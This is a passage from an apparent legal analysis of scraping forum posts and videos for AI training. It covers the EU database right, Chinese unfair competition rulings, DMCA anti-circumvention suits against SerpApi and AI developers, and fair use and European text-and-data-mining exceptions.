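A platform without a contract may still have a database right, which lasts 15 years and lets the maker of a database prevent others from extracting or re-using a substantial part of it. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the CJEU held that the investment this right protects doesn't include the cost of creating the material, and so excluded the effort of drawing up lists of horses for races. The rule suits a forum fairly well, since users create the posts and the company spends its money on gathering and moderating them.

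The French classified advertising site Leboncoin, whose users write the advertisements, has used the right in this way against a competitor that copied property listings from the site. In October 2022 the Cour de cassation upheld a ruling that Leboncoin was the maker of a protected database and that the competitor had infringed its right.

*CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021) adds a requirement that the copying cause harm. CV-Online ran a website with job advertisements. Melons ran a search engine that indexed job sites, showed a few details from each advertisement and linked to the original. The CJEU held that this was extraction and re-use, but that CV-Online could prohibit it only if the copying threatened the company's chance of recovering its investment. National courts had to weigh that against the interests of users and competitors. Ben's dataset does more harm than a search engine,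 because people who download it don't need to visit the forum. If the forum also sells its posts for training, a free copy of all of them directly threatens that income.

Unlike a contract, the database right also binds people who never agreed to it. The CJEU held in *British Horseracing Board* that someone can infringe it by taking the database's contents from another source. So Company C could be liable to a European forum even though it only downloaded Ben's copy.

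But Ana's forum is American, and the right belongs only to makers based in the EU. An Irish subsidiary might qualify if it had made the investment itself and not just signed the contracts with European users. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the right after leaving the EU, and for databases made since 2021 it generally requires a maker based in the UK.

A platform in Germany that has no database right might turn to unfair competition law. But in *Flugvermittlung im Internet* (2014), another case brought by Ryanair, the Federal Court of Justice held that a travel site did not compete unfairly merely by ignoring terms that banned booking through intermediaries. The court indicated that the result might be different if the site had overcome a technical barrier.

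### Unfair competition in China

Chinese courts protect platforms more directly. Dianping, a restaurant review site, sued the search company Baidu for showing large numbers of its users' reviews in Baidu's map service. Baidu had followed Dianping's robots.txt file, but the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court held in 2017 that this didn't settle how much of the content it could use. Readers could get the reviews from Baidu without visiting Dianping, which had spent heavily on collecting them. Dianping won 3 million yuan in damages without having to own the reviews or prove that Baidu had accepted its terms.

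Users' consent mattered more in a case between Weibo, a social network, and Maimai, a professional networking app that had collected personal details from Weibo accounts. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court held in 2016 that a company obtaining such data through a platform's interface needs three permissions. Users must permit the platform to collect the data, the platform must permit the other company to take it, and users must permit that company to use it. Under this rule, a company would need permission from both Ana and the platform.

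The courts developed these rules from broad provisions in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. A revised version, in force since 15 October 2025, covers data expressly. It forbids businesses to obtain or use another business's lawfully held data through fraud, bypassing technical measures or other improper means, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition.

Ben would be at serious risk under this law if he ran a business and had disguised his scraper. A student who published a small dataset for research would be safer, because the student may not be a business and the dataset would hardly replace the forum. Company C's position is less clear, because it used the data but didn't obtain it by deception or break through any barrier.

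Alsup worried about giving platforms control over data they don't own. Under the Chinese approach, platforms get much of that control to protect their investment, but it is limited by a requirement of harm to competition, which a breach of contract claim doesn't have.

### Whether users can enforce the ban

Ana might want to enforce the scraping ban herself if the forum does nothing. She has a contract with the forum, and Ben may have one too, but they have none with each other. In California she would have to show that protecting users like her was a motivating purpose of his contract with the forum, under the same test that prevents Ben from relying on her licence. She would also have to show that letting her sue fits what he and the forum intended.

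She could quote the platforms on the first point. Reddit tells the court that its restrictions protect users' privacy and their choice to delete posts, and if that is right, users look like people the contract is meant to benefit. The second point is harder because scraping bans typically apply unless the company consents, so the company decides who may scrape. A court would probably conclude that nobody intended to let millions of users each sue a scraper, since the platform could then no longer sell permission without risking lawsuits from its own users.

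Preemption would also be a problem, because Ana owns the copyright in her report and a contract claim against Ben for copying it would be very hard to distinguish from an infringement claim. A privacy claim would have a better chance, but only if Ben had promised in the contract to respect her privacy, and a general ban on automated access doesn't clearly include that promise.

She also can't easily make the forum act. Terms of service tend to let the company block and sue scrapers without promising users that it will. If the forum had specifically promised to protect her data, she could sue the forum, but not Ben, for breaking that promise. Otherwise the forum may ignore the scraping, or settle with Ben and sell him permission to continue.

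## Technical barriers and who may sue over them

Ana can't easily enforce the forum's scraping ban, but she may have another claim if the forum blocked automated visitors and Ben bypassed the block. Section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits bypassing certain technical barriers around copyrighted works. It applies to Ben even if he never accepted the forum's terms, and it isn't subject to preemption because it is federal law. Reddit, Google and a group of YouTube creators have all sued under it over scraping, with different results.

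### Access controls and copy controls

Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, mainly out of concern about pirated films, music and software. Section 1201 treats two kinds of barrier differently. An access control, such as a password, keeps people from reaching a work. A copy control lets them see or hear the work but keeps them from copying it.

| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing it | prohibited, section 1201(a)(1) | not prohibited |
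| Supplying tools or services for bypassing it | prohibited, section 1201(a)(2) | prohibited, section 1201(b) |

To let people with lawful access to a work make fair use copies, Congress did not prohibit bypassing copy controls. So if a video site's measures only prevent copying, a developer who bypasses them to download videos for training doesn't violate section 1201, though the download may infringe copyright.

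To win against someone who bypassed an access control, a plaintiff has to show that:

- the barrier protected a copyrighted work
- in normal operation, it made visitors supply information or go through some process to reach the work
- it did this with the copyright owner's authority
- the defendant got round it without that authority
- the plaintiff suffered an injury

A newspaper that puts a paywall around its own articles can easily show that their owner authorised the barrier. A forum's users own the posts behind its barrier, so the forum has to show that those users authorised it, at least through the terms they accepted.

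Under section 1203, "any person injured" by a violation may sue. This wording doesn't mention ownership, so a platform with only a non-exclusive licence can try to rely on it. *Google's Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201's Expansive Reach*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that courts have long disagreed about who can sue under section 1201, what counts as a protected measure and what counts as bypassing one.

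Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses from the ban on bypassing access controls. The current exemptions let university researchers bypass these controls for text and data mining on films and electronic books. But the university must own its copies or hold a licence with no time limit, so the exemptions don't cover someone who scrapes a forum.

### Why plaintiffs prefer it to infringement claims

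Most courts don't require copyright registration for a section 1201 claim, although an infringement claim over an American work does require it. This helps users who have never registered a post or video.

Fair use may also be no defence to a section 1201 claim. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit reasoned that the DMCA is about bypassing barriers, not what people do with the material afterwards. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door openers, the Federal Circuit instead required a reasonable connection between the bypassing and copyright infringement, which would help a developer whose copying was fair use. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* but did not decide whether fair use can excuse circumvention.

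Plaintiffs can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving a loss. The golf channel Golfholics has 62 videos in Snap's dataset. If downloading each one counted as a separate act, Golfholics could claim between $12,400 and $155,000 from a developer that had downloaded them all, even if it had registered none of them. How to count acts is less clear when a scraper gets past a barrier once and then copies thousands of pages. SerpApi, which Google sued under section 1201, calculated that the minimum award for the searches Google alleged would be $7.06 trillion, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

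### Reddit v. SerpApi

SerpApi sends automated searches to Google and sells the results. One of its customers is Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Reddit alleged that the two companies got past SearchGuard, the system Google uses to tell human visitors from automated ones, and used SerpApi's searches to collect excerpts from Reddit posts.

On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan let Reddit's main claims go ahead, even though SerpApi was scraping Google's pages rather than Reddit's, Reddit had not built the barrier, and Reddit had only a non-exclusive licence to nearly all the posts.

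A plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury, and Engelmayer found that Reddit had plausibly alleged several. As Loeb & Loeb explain, Reddit had written tens of thousands of posts and comments, so it had some copyrights of its own to protect. It had also promised users that they could delete their posts, and its reputation could suffer if deleted posts remained available elsewhere. Other AI companies had paid Reddit for a licence, but Perplexity had less reason to do so if it could get the posts through SerpApi.

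Reddit also had to be a "person injured" under section 1203. SerpApi argued that the term covers only copyright owners. Engelmayer held that it covers anyone whose interests the law arguably protects. The DMCA was meant to make it safe to distribute copyrighted works online, and Reddit "epitomizes" the kind of marketplace Congress had in mind, according to a passage quoted in MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026).

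Lost licence fees helped Reddit's case, although the same kind of loss had made X's claims against Bright Data look like disguised copyright claims. Smaller forums may not be able to show similar losses. A forum that sells no data and writes few posts of its own would have to rely on harm to its reputation or on costs the scraper caused.

Reddit showed through two agreements that the copyright owners had authorised access controls. Users had granted rights to Reddit in the user agreement, and Reddit had let Google use their posts under a contract that restricted the use and required protection against unauthorised access. Engelmayer held that the owner need only have broadly authorised measures that control access, not SearchGuard in particular. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies may be in a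 stronger position if their contracts spell out who may protect the data and how.

On Engelmayer's reading, Reddit's users had authorised a barrier on Google's website, though they may not have known it. Alsup reasoned in the X case that a non-exclusive licence gives a platform no power to exclude others from users' posts. Engelmayer's reading lets a platform with such a licence come close to excluding them, provided it uses a technical barrier and not just a contract. The rulings are compatible because Alsup applied limits on state law and Engelmayer applied a federal statute, but they give platforms very different amounts of control.

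Engelmayer also held that Perplexity could itself be liable for circumvention, not just as a customer, because it allegedly set up and ran the searches. A model developer therefore can't assume that a scraping company it hires will bear all the liability.

Three of Reddit's claims failed. Its claim under section 1201(b), on tools for bypassing copy controls, failed because SearchGuard blocks access to a page but doesn't limit what people do with it afterwards. The claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition were preempted because they were essentially about unauthorised copying, and bypassing a barrier didn't make them different enough to avoid preemption. In Reddit's case against Anthropic, however, Judge Thompson had treated bypassing as an extra element that saves an unjust enrichment claim. The claim of a conspiracy between SerpApi and Perplexity survived because it rested on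 the alleged DMCA violation and an agreement to commit it.

### Google v. SerpApi

Google, which built SearchGuard, also sued SerpApi in California in December 2025, but it has lost twice. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers first dismissed its complaint on 20 July 2026, for two reasons. One was that SearchGuard doesn't control access to a copyrighted work when the search results contain none. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that Google had alleged only that its results often come with an information panel that "may contain some copyrighted content". The judge permanently dismissed the part of the case that concerned results without copyrighted content.

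Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that the judge found Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority for results containing copyrighted material. The judge let Google try again on this point.

The passage on the permanent dismissal concerns only search results without any copyrighted content, so Novaknown goes too far in treating the dismissal as a finding that ordinary search results are not copyrighted works. Less than two weeks after the dismissal, Engelmayer held that excerpts of several sentences from Reddit posts could be original enough for copyright, so a results page that quotes posts at that length may well contain protected works.

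In a new complaint filed on 10 August, Google cited four sources of authority: its Reddit licence, agreements with two unnamed companies, and its own privacy policy. One of the unnamed companies had licensed millions of works to Google and required it to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect them, according to PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open*. In its motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had neither disclosed nor quoted any of the three agreements.

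Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four on 9 November. She called the allegations about one of the unnamed companies "bare and conclusory". Google's own privacy policy doesn't show permission from copyright owners. Google had until 30 November to amend its complaint again or have the case dismissed for good. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the judge has not declared SerpApi's scraping lawful.

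Google won several other points. According to Novaknown, the judge accepted that the company had standing, that disguising automated requests as human ones counts as circumvention, and that owners can give authority without a written contract. These rulings would help a plaintiff with better evidence of the owners' permission.

The two judges reached different results on the Reddit licence. One likely reason is that Reddit doesn't own most of the posts, so its contract with Google shows what Reddit wanted but not what the users who wrote them had agreed to. Reddit used its user agreement to show that, and it also described the contract in more detail. Engelmayer distinguished the July ruling because Google had then alleged little beyond having licences. He ruled before Google filed its new complaint, so he did not address the November decision.

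The courts may also disagree about who can sue. Meredith Rose, a DMCA specialist at the non-profit Public Knowledge, read the July ruling as limiting standing to copyright owners, exclusive licensees and whoever makes or deploys the barrier. Reddit is none of these for most of the posts in Google's results, and Rose thought the ruling was bad news for it, according to TooLongDidntRead's *Google Won't Give Up Odd War Against AI Web Scraping*. That prediction proved wrong, at least in New York, where Engelmayer read "any person injured" more broadly.

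### Why ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention

Ziff Davis, the publisher of sites such as Mashable, sued OpenAI for copying its articles. It alleged that OpenAI violated section 1201 by ignoring the instructions in the publisher's robots.txt files. Stein (2025) dismissed that claim in *Opinion & Order* on 15 December 2025.

Robots.txt doesn't require a crawler to supply any information or go through any process before opening a page, and the crawler can open the page without reading the file. Judge Stein called the file's instructions "merely requests" in a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). He also concluded that OpenAI had not circumvented anything, because it had disregarded a request rather than got around a barrier.

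| | Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | Google v. SerpApi | Reddit v. SerpApi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | robots.txt | SearchGuard | SearchGuard |
| Plaintiff | publisher of the articles | operator of the barrier | licensee of most of the posts |
| Owners' authority | not the issue | not plausibly alleged | plausibly alleged |
| Circumvention | no | plausibly alleged | plausibly alleged |
| Result | claim dismissed | dismissed twice | main claims go ahead |

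Robots.txt may still matter under other laws, such as the unfair competition law Reddit is using against Anthropic. In the EU, a machine-readable instruction can affect whether text and data mining is lawful.

### The YouTube creators' lawsuits

Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channels, has brought a series of proposed class actions with the golf creators Matt Fisher and Golfholics. The plaintiffs accuse AI companies of bypassing YouTube's protections to download videos for training. As copyright owners, they don't face Reddit's problem of suing over other people's works. They can also say that they authorise the protections on their own videos, while Google could not say this for the owners of material in its search results.

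YouTube's terms forbid downloading videos except where YouTube allows it, but the plaintiffs are not relying on the terms as the technical barrier. Someone who ignores a written rule hasn't bypassed a technical measure, just as OpenAI didn't bypass one by ignoring robots.txt. The terms do help show what the technical measures are for, and that the company downloading the videos had no permission from YouTube.

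The companies have argued that YouTube's measures only prevent downloading, since anyone can watch a public video. That would make them copy controls, and section 1201 doesn't prohibit bypassing copy controls. According to MLex's *YouTube creators oppose Snap motion to dismiss US copyright claims* (2026), the creators reply that YouTube gives viewers a controlled stream and that watching it is not legally "access" to the video.

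A New York court had already considered this question in record companies' suit against Udio, an AI music generator that allegedly copied recordings from YouTube to train its model. Udio argued that YouTube's technical measures only prevented copying, but Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the section 1201 claim go ahead in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports. He held that the companies had plausibly alleged measures that control access, according to Internet Cases' *DMCA anticircumvention for training AI models*.

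ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made the same argument against the creators and also argued in its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Complaint* (2026) that they had no standing. The creators then rewrote their complaint, replacing a general description of YouTube's protections with a list of five separate measures, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Video creator Ted Entertainment now alleges YouTube videos have not just 1* (2026).

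Four judges refused to dismiss lawsuits of this kind within about three months:

- Snap, 19 August 2026. Judge André Birotte in the Central District of California let the creators' claims go ahead, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).
- ByteDance, 2 October. A judge in the Northern District of California found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
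- Apple, 9 October. Judge Richard Seeborg, in the same district, let the case continue, as MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reports. Apple had argued that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*.
- Runway, early November. A federal judge in New York found the allegations sufficient for now in a proposed class action over videos that YouTube users had posted, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

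The ByteDance ruling is the most informative on harm. If bypassing one protective measure is enough, the creators don't need to win on all five. The other three results show that the theory has persuaded several judges, but these are trial court decisions, which don't bind other courts.

OpenAI's motion to dismiss is set for a hearing on 17 December 2026, according to Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026). Amazon has asked a Seattle court to dismiss a similar case on different grounds, arguing that the creators' allegations are "entirely speculative" because they failed to connect Amazon to the datasets that list their videos, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.

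### Pages that every human can read

SerpApi and Perplexity objected that SearchGuard can't control access to pages anyone can open. *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a dispute over printer cartridges, gave them some support. The Sixth Circuit held that an electronic check did not control access to a printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front.

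Engelmayer answered that SearchGuard doesn't leave the pages "freely readable" in this way. It checks visitors and treats machines differently from people, like a facial recognition system that opens a front door only for residents. The comparison is imperfect, since residents are a small group and SearchGuard lets in any human. But a cinema that sells tickets to everyone still controls access. The test under the statute is whether visitors must go through a process to reach the work, so the work doesn't have to be secret.

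The objection is stronger as a complaint about policy. Under this reading, a researcher who may lawfully copy a hundred public posts by hand could break federal law by collecting the same posts with a program. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, argues that such lawsuits are attempts to charge for access to the open web and will shut out ordinary users as well as AI companies. SerpApi accused Google and Reddit of trying to "wall off the open Internet", according to The Next Web. SerpApi has an obvious interest in keeping other people's pages open because it sells access to them, but that interest doesn't make the concern less valid.

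Courts have been more willing to allow scraping of public pages under another federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that this probably doesn't cover scraping profiles that anyone can view, even though LinkedIn had tried to block the scraper. Because the Act protects computers and section 1201 protects copyrighted works, a company can comply with one and violate the other.

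The argument about YouTube is harder to settle. The creators' distinction between a stream and a file makes technical sense, but the statute prohibits bypassing controls on access to a *work*, and someone who watches a whole video has arguably had access to the work. On that view, a measure that only prevents downloading is a copy control. The creators can answer that YouTube's measures determine how any viewer's device gets the video, so they control access as well as copying. The answer depends partly on how each measure works, and no federal appeals court appears to have decided the question for YouTube.

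### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

All these rulings came at the pleading stage, when judges assume the facts in a complaint are true and ask only whether they could support a claim. No court has found that SerpApi, Perplexity, Snap, ByteDance, Apple or Runway violated section 1201.

The creators will have to prove that each company downloaded their videos and show how it did so. A video's presence in a public dataset is only indirect evidence, because a company may have used part of the dataset or none of it. The creators will also need technical evidence that YouTube's measures control access, and a court will have to decide whether so many different creators can sue as a class. Reddit will have to produce the contracts it described and show that SerpApi's service cost it money or damaged its reputation.

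### If Ben got round the forum's barrier

Suppose the forum had a working system for blocking automated visitors and Ben disguised his scraper to get past it. If American law applies, both Ana and the forum may be able to sue him. Ana owns the copyright in her report and photograph, and on Engelmayer's broad view of authority, she probably authorised the barrier when she accepted terms that let the forum operate the service. She wouldn't have to register either work before suing, but $200 for a single act wouldn't cover the cost of a lawsuit. A class action would make more sense, as it did for the YouTube creators.

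The forum would have to show its own injury. If it sells posts for training, lost sales would probably be enough in New York. In California, it could also rely on running the barrier, which apparently gave Google standing. In either court, it should describe the terms through which its users authorised the barrier, since Google's case failed for lack of such details. If the forum had only a robots.txt file, neither it nor Ana would have a claim under section 1201.

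Company C is in a better position if it only downloaded Ben's finished dataset, because it didn't bypass any barrier itself. That would change if C had directed the scraping, as Perplexity allegedly did, or if Ben had published a list of links and C had bypassed the barrier to download the posts. Ben would take a further risk by supplying a download tool with the list. Section 1201(a)(2) prohibits tools that are designed or marketed mainly for bypassing access controls, or that have little other commercial use.

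The result could be different for posts under an open licence. Authors who use version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences agree not to forbid technical changes needed to use the work, including changes needed to circumvent protective measures. If Stack Overflow blocked scrapers and Ben got round the block to copy answers licensed under that version, he could argue that he had the copyright owners' authority. The company could reply that those authors had also accepted its terms and so authorised its barrier. No court has yet had to decide which permission prevails.

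## Copying and redistributing without a licence

Ben has no licence from Ana or the forum, so he could not grant one to Company C. Both may still be acting lawfully if copyright law allows the copying without permission. In the United States that depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case. The EU, the UK, Japan and Singapore have specific exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large numbers of works. Nearly all of these rules are more favourable to copying posts to train a model, as C does, than to copying them to give to other people, as Ben does.

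### Three American rulings on training

Under section 107 of the US Copyright Act, courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose and character, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. The defendant has to prove that the use was fair. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose or gives the work a new character.

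In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge Alsup, who had also decided X's case against Bright Data, held that training the Claude models on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The settlement covered only books with a timely copyright registration, a condition that very few forum posts would meet.

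Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in favour of Meta, which had trained its Llama models on pirated books. Chhabria thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with similar works. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he considered this "indirect substitution" highly relevant but found that the authors who sued had not done enough to support the argument. Alsup had compared such competition to the kind that results from teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because one person with a model can produce countless competing works with little effort.

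*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) is the first federal appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use. Ross built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. According to the opinion, a contractor called LegalEase wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. Many of the questions were based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit agreed that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

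Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, expects the reasoning to spread. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The court stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The product returned passages from existing opinions without generating new text.

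None of the three cases was about posts scraped from the web. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*, written before August 2026, calls it surprising that no American or European court had yet ruled on liability for training on scraped content.

### The purpose of the copying

Both California judges considered training a general-purpose model highly transformative. The first factor probably favours C if it trains a chatbot that can write poems, fix code and suggest hikes, but *Ross* is the closer precedent if C builds an app that answers hikers' questions in place of the forum. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. The Third Circuit treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing product, and called the use "minimally transformative at best" in a passage quoted by TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone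 else's editorial* (2026).

C also has to justify the copy it downloaded and any copy it keeps. Alsup analysed Anthropic's library separately from the training, partly because "not every copy was even necessary nor used for training LLMs", as quoted by Loeb & Loeb (2025). He also counted it against Anthropic that it had started from unauthorised copies. C did too, since Ben had no right to publish the posts. C can answer that it didn't avoid paying for a copy, because anyone could read the posts for free, whereas the pirated books were on sale. That distinction is reasonable, but C would be safer if it trained on the posts promptly and then deleted them.

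Because Ben doesn't train any models himself, he has to argue that he supplies material for other people's fair uses, and American courts have been wary of that argument. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the Sixth Circuit held that a copy shop selling students packs of photocopied readings could not defend its own commercial copying by pointing to what the students did with the packs. Ben charges nothing, which helps him a little. But the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, also charged nothing when it lent out complete scans of books, and it lost in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The Second Circuit accepted that the lending was non-commercial but held that it was not fair use, because the scans served the same purpose as the books.

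Calling the files a dataset doesn't change this. Alsup noted in the *Order on Fair Use* that people sometimes called the pirate libraries datasets, although the libraries contained the full text of books. Sookman (2025) points out that Alsup allowed Anthropic to scan its purchased books partly because the company did not redistribute any copies.

Of the companies in the three cases, LegalEase most resembles a dataset publisher, because it turned someone else's text into training material and delivered it to a developer. But Ross accepted for the appeal that it was responsible for LegalEase's copying, so the court did not have to assess LegalEase separately. Chhabria's fair use ruling in *Kadrey* also left a claim about distribution undecided. Meta had obtained books through file-sharing software that can upload to others while it downloads, and the authors claimed separately that Meta had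 distributed their books in this way.

Publishing complete copies can be fair use. In April 2026 the Third Circuit held that a website's fair use defence for posting building standards was likely to succeed, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026). But those standards had become part of building codes, and people need to be able to read the rules they must follow. That reason doesn't apply to Ana's trail report, which nobody is required to follow.

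### The nature of the posts and the amount copied

The second factor slightly favours both Ben and C for most posts. Ana's report is largely factual and was already published, though her photograph is more creative. This factor is unlikely to decide a case, since it had little effect on the result in Bartz and Kadrey even though those cases concerned highly creative books.

Both of them copied everything, which normally counts against a defendant but may not matter much for C. In *Ross*, the trial judge looked at how much of the copied material was "made accessible to a public", as Frankfurt Kurnit explains, and found this factor favoured Ross because its customers never saw the headnotes. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), high school students sued over Turnitin, a service that stored their full essays to detect plagiarism. The Fourth Circuit held that this was fair use. Turnitin compared the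 essays but did not publish them. C can make the same argument if its model doesn't reproduce posts. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert could not get any model to output more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books.

Ben makes every word available to the public, so under the trial judge's test in *Ross*, this factor weighs about as heavily against him as it could.

### The effect on the market

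Ana doesn't sell her report, so C's model is unlikely to take sales from it. Chhabria's theory about a flood of similar works suits novelists better than people who post for free. A professional YouTube creator could use it if there were evidence that AI-made videos were taking viewers away. So could someone who sells photographs and also posts them.

Ben's dataset can replace the posts because it contains them. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), a company recorded nearly all American television and let clients search for a word, then watch, save and share clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit held that providing the clips was not fair use, partly because it deprived Fox of licence fees. Offering forum posts for download resembles providing the clips, while a searchable index of the posts would resemble the search function, which Fox did not challenge.

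Ben has a better case if he gives access only to researchers who need the posts to check a published result, leaves out photographs and removes posts when their authors ask. Even then, he would rely on arguments that no court has accepted for a dataset of posts. Under the existing rulings, C's training of a general-purpose model is more likely than not to be fair use, but offering the posts for public download, as Ben does, probably isn't fair use.

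### When the platform collects the licence fees

Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. Every unpaid use deprives the owner of a possible fee, so if such fees always counted, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit avoided this problem by counting only fees lost in "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". Texaco had photocopied journal articles for its scientists when it could have bought permission through a clearing house, and the lost fees counted against it.

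The Third Circuit's approach in *Ross* is closer to *Texaco*. The court found that the market for licensing headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing", according to Mills, and noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own products on them. The trial judge first wanted a jury to decide whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell headnotes for training. In a later opinion, quoted by Sookman (2025), he concluded that a potential market was enough. According to Sterne Kessler, Ross argued on appeal that there was no market for individual headnotes and that nobody else had used them for AI.

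Posts have a market by that standard, since Reddit sells them. But Thomson Reuters owned its headnotes and would have received the fees, whereas if C had paid for Ana's report, the money would have gone to the forum rather than Ana.

Ana can argue that a lost sale harms the market for her work no matter who would have received the money, because section 107 refers to the work's market and value, not the author's income. She can also still sell permission herself. Tech Policy Press describes schemes that would let creators do this, including a "license to scrape" for people with YouTube channels.

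C could answer that the forum's customers pay for fast access, fresh posts and a clean file, not for the copyright, hardly any of which the forum owns. C could add that fair use protects the incentive to create, and that Ana wrote her report without expecting payment. The amounts are also tiny. Reddit reported more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments in its stock market filing, so its $203 million in data deals comes to a little over one cent per post or comment.

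No court has decided how the forum's sales should count in measuring the author's loss, but I think a court would find it best to treat them as evidence that buyers exist and then count only what the author could realistically have earned from those buyers. That would be close to nothing for a trail report and perhaps a meaningful sum for a channel with thousands of hours of video. The forum's own loss may be much larger, but the forum can't recover that loss through Ana's copyright.

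### The European exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rightholders can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, unless the rightholders have expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner".

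| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | research organisations, libraries, museums and similar bodies | anyone |
| Purpose | scientific research | any |
| Rights reservation | has no effect | removes the work from the exception |
| Contract terms against mining | unenforceable under Article 7 | can be enforceable |
| Publishing the copies | not covered | not covered |

The last row matters most to Ben. Both articles permit reproductions and extractions, but not communicating works to the public. Even a university that may lawfully scrape the forum can't put the posts online under Article 3. German law goes slightly further for non-commercial research, though it doesn't cover a public download page. It allows researchers to share copies with a defined group working on a joint project, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the research.

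### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found a link to one of his pictures in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links with captions. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, had downloaded a watermarked preview of the picture from a picture agency's website in late 2021. It used software to check whether the image matched its caption, then published the link and the caption. The agency's terms forbade visitors to use automated programs to access the site or its content for any purpose.

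In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim under the German version of Article 3. According to Clifford Chance, the court held that compiling a dataset counts as research even though the training comes later. LAION gave the dataset away, and others' commercial use of it did not make LAION's own work commercial. Although it didn't need to address Article 4, the court also thought that the agency's ban was probably a valid reservation under that article, and that Kneschke could rely on the ban even though the agency had written it.

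The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025, but disagreed with the lower court about the reservation. It held that a ban in ordinary language was not machine-readable with the technology available in 2021, so LAION could also rely on the exception in Article 4. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which does not appear to have ruled.

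The case is a narrower victory for training datasets than people often suggest. The only copy in dispute was the one LAION made to compare the picture with its caption. LAION published no pictures, so the judgments don't help someone who publishes them. It also did not train a model on the photograph, so the courts did not have to decide whether a company that downloads it for training is covered.

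### Whether a platform can reserve rights for its users

Under Article 4, a reservation must come from the "rightholders". Ana is the rightholder for her report, but she can't edit the forum's robots.txt file or its terms. If no one else could make the reservation, she would have to write it into her post, where a crawler would probably miss it.

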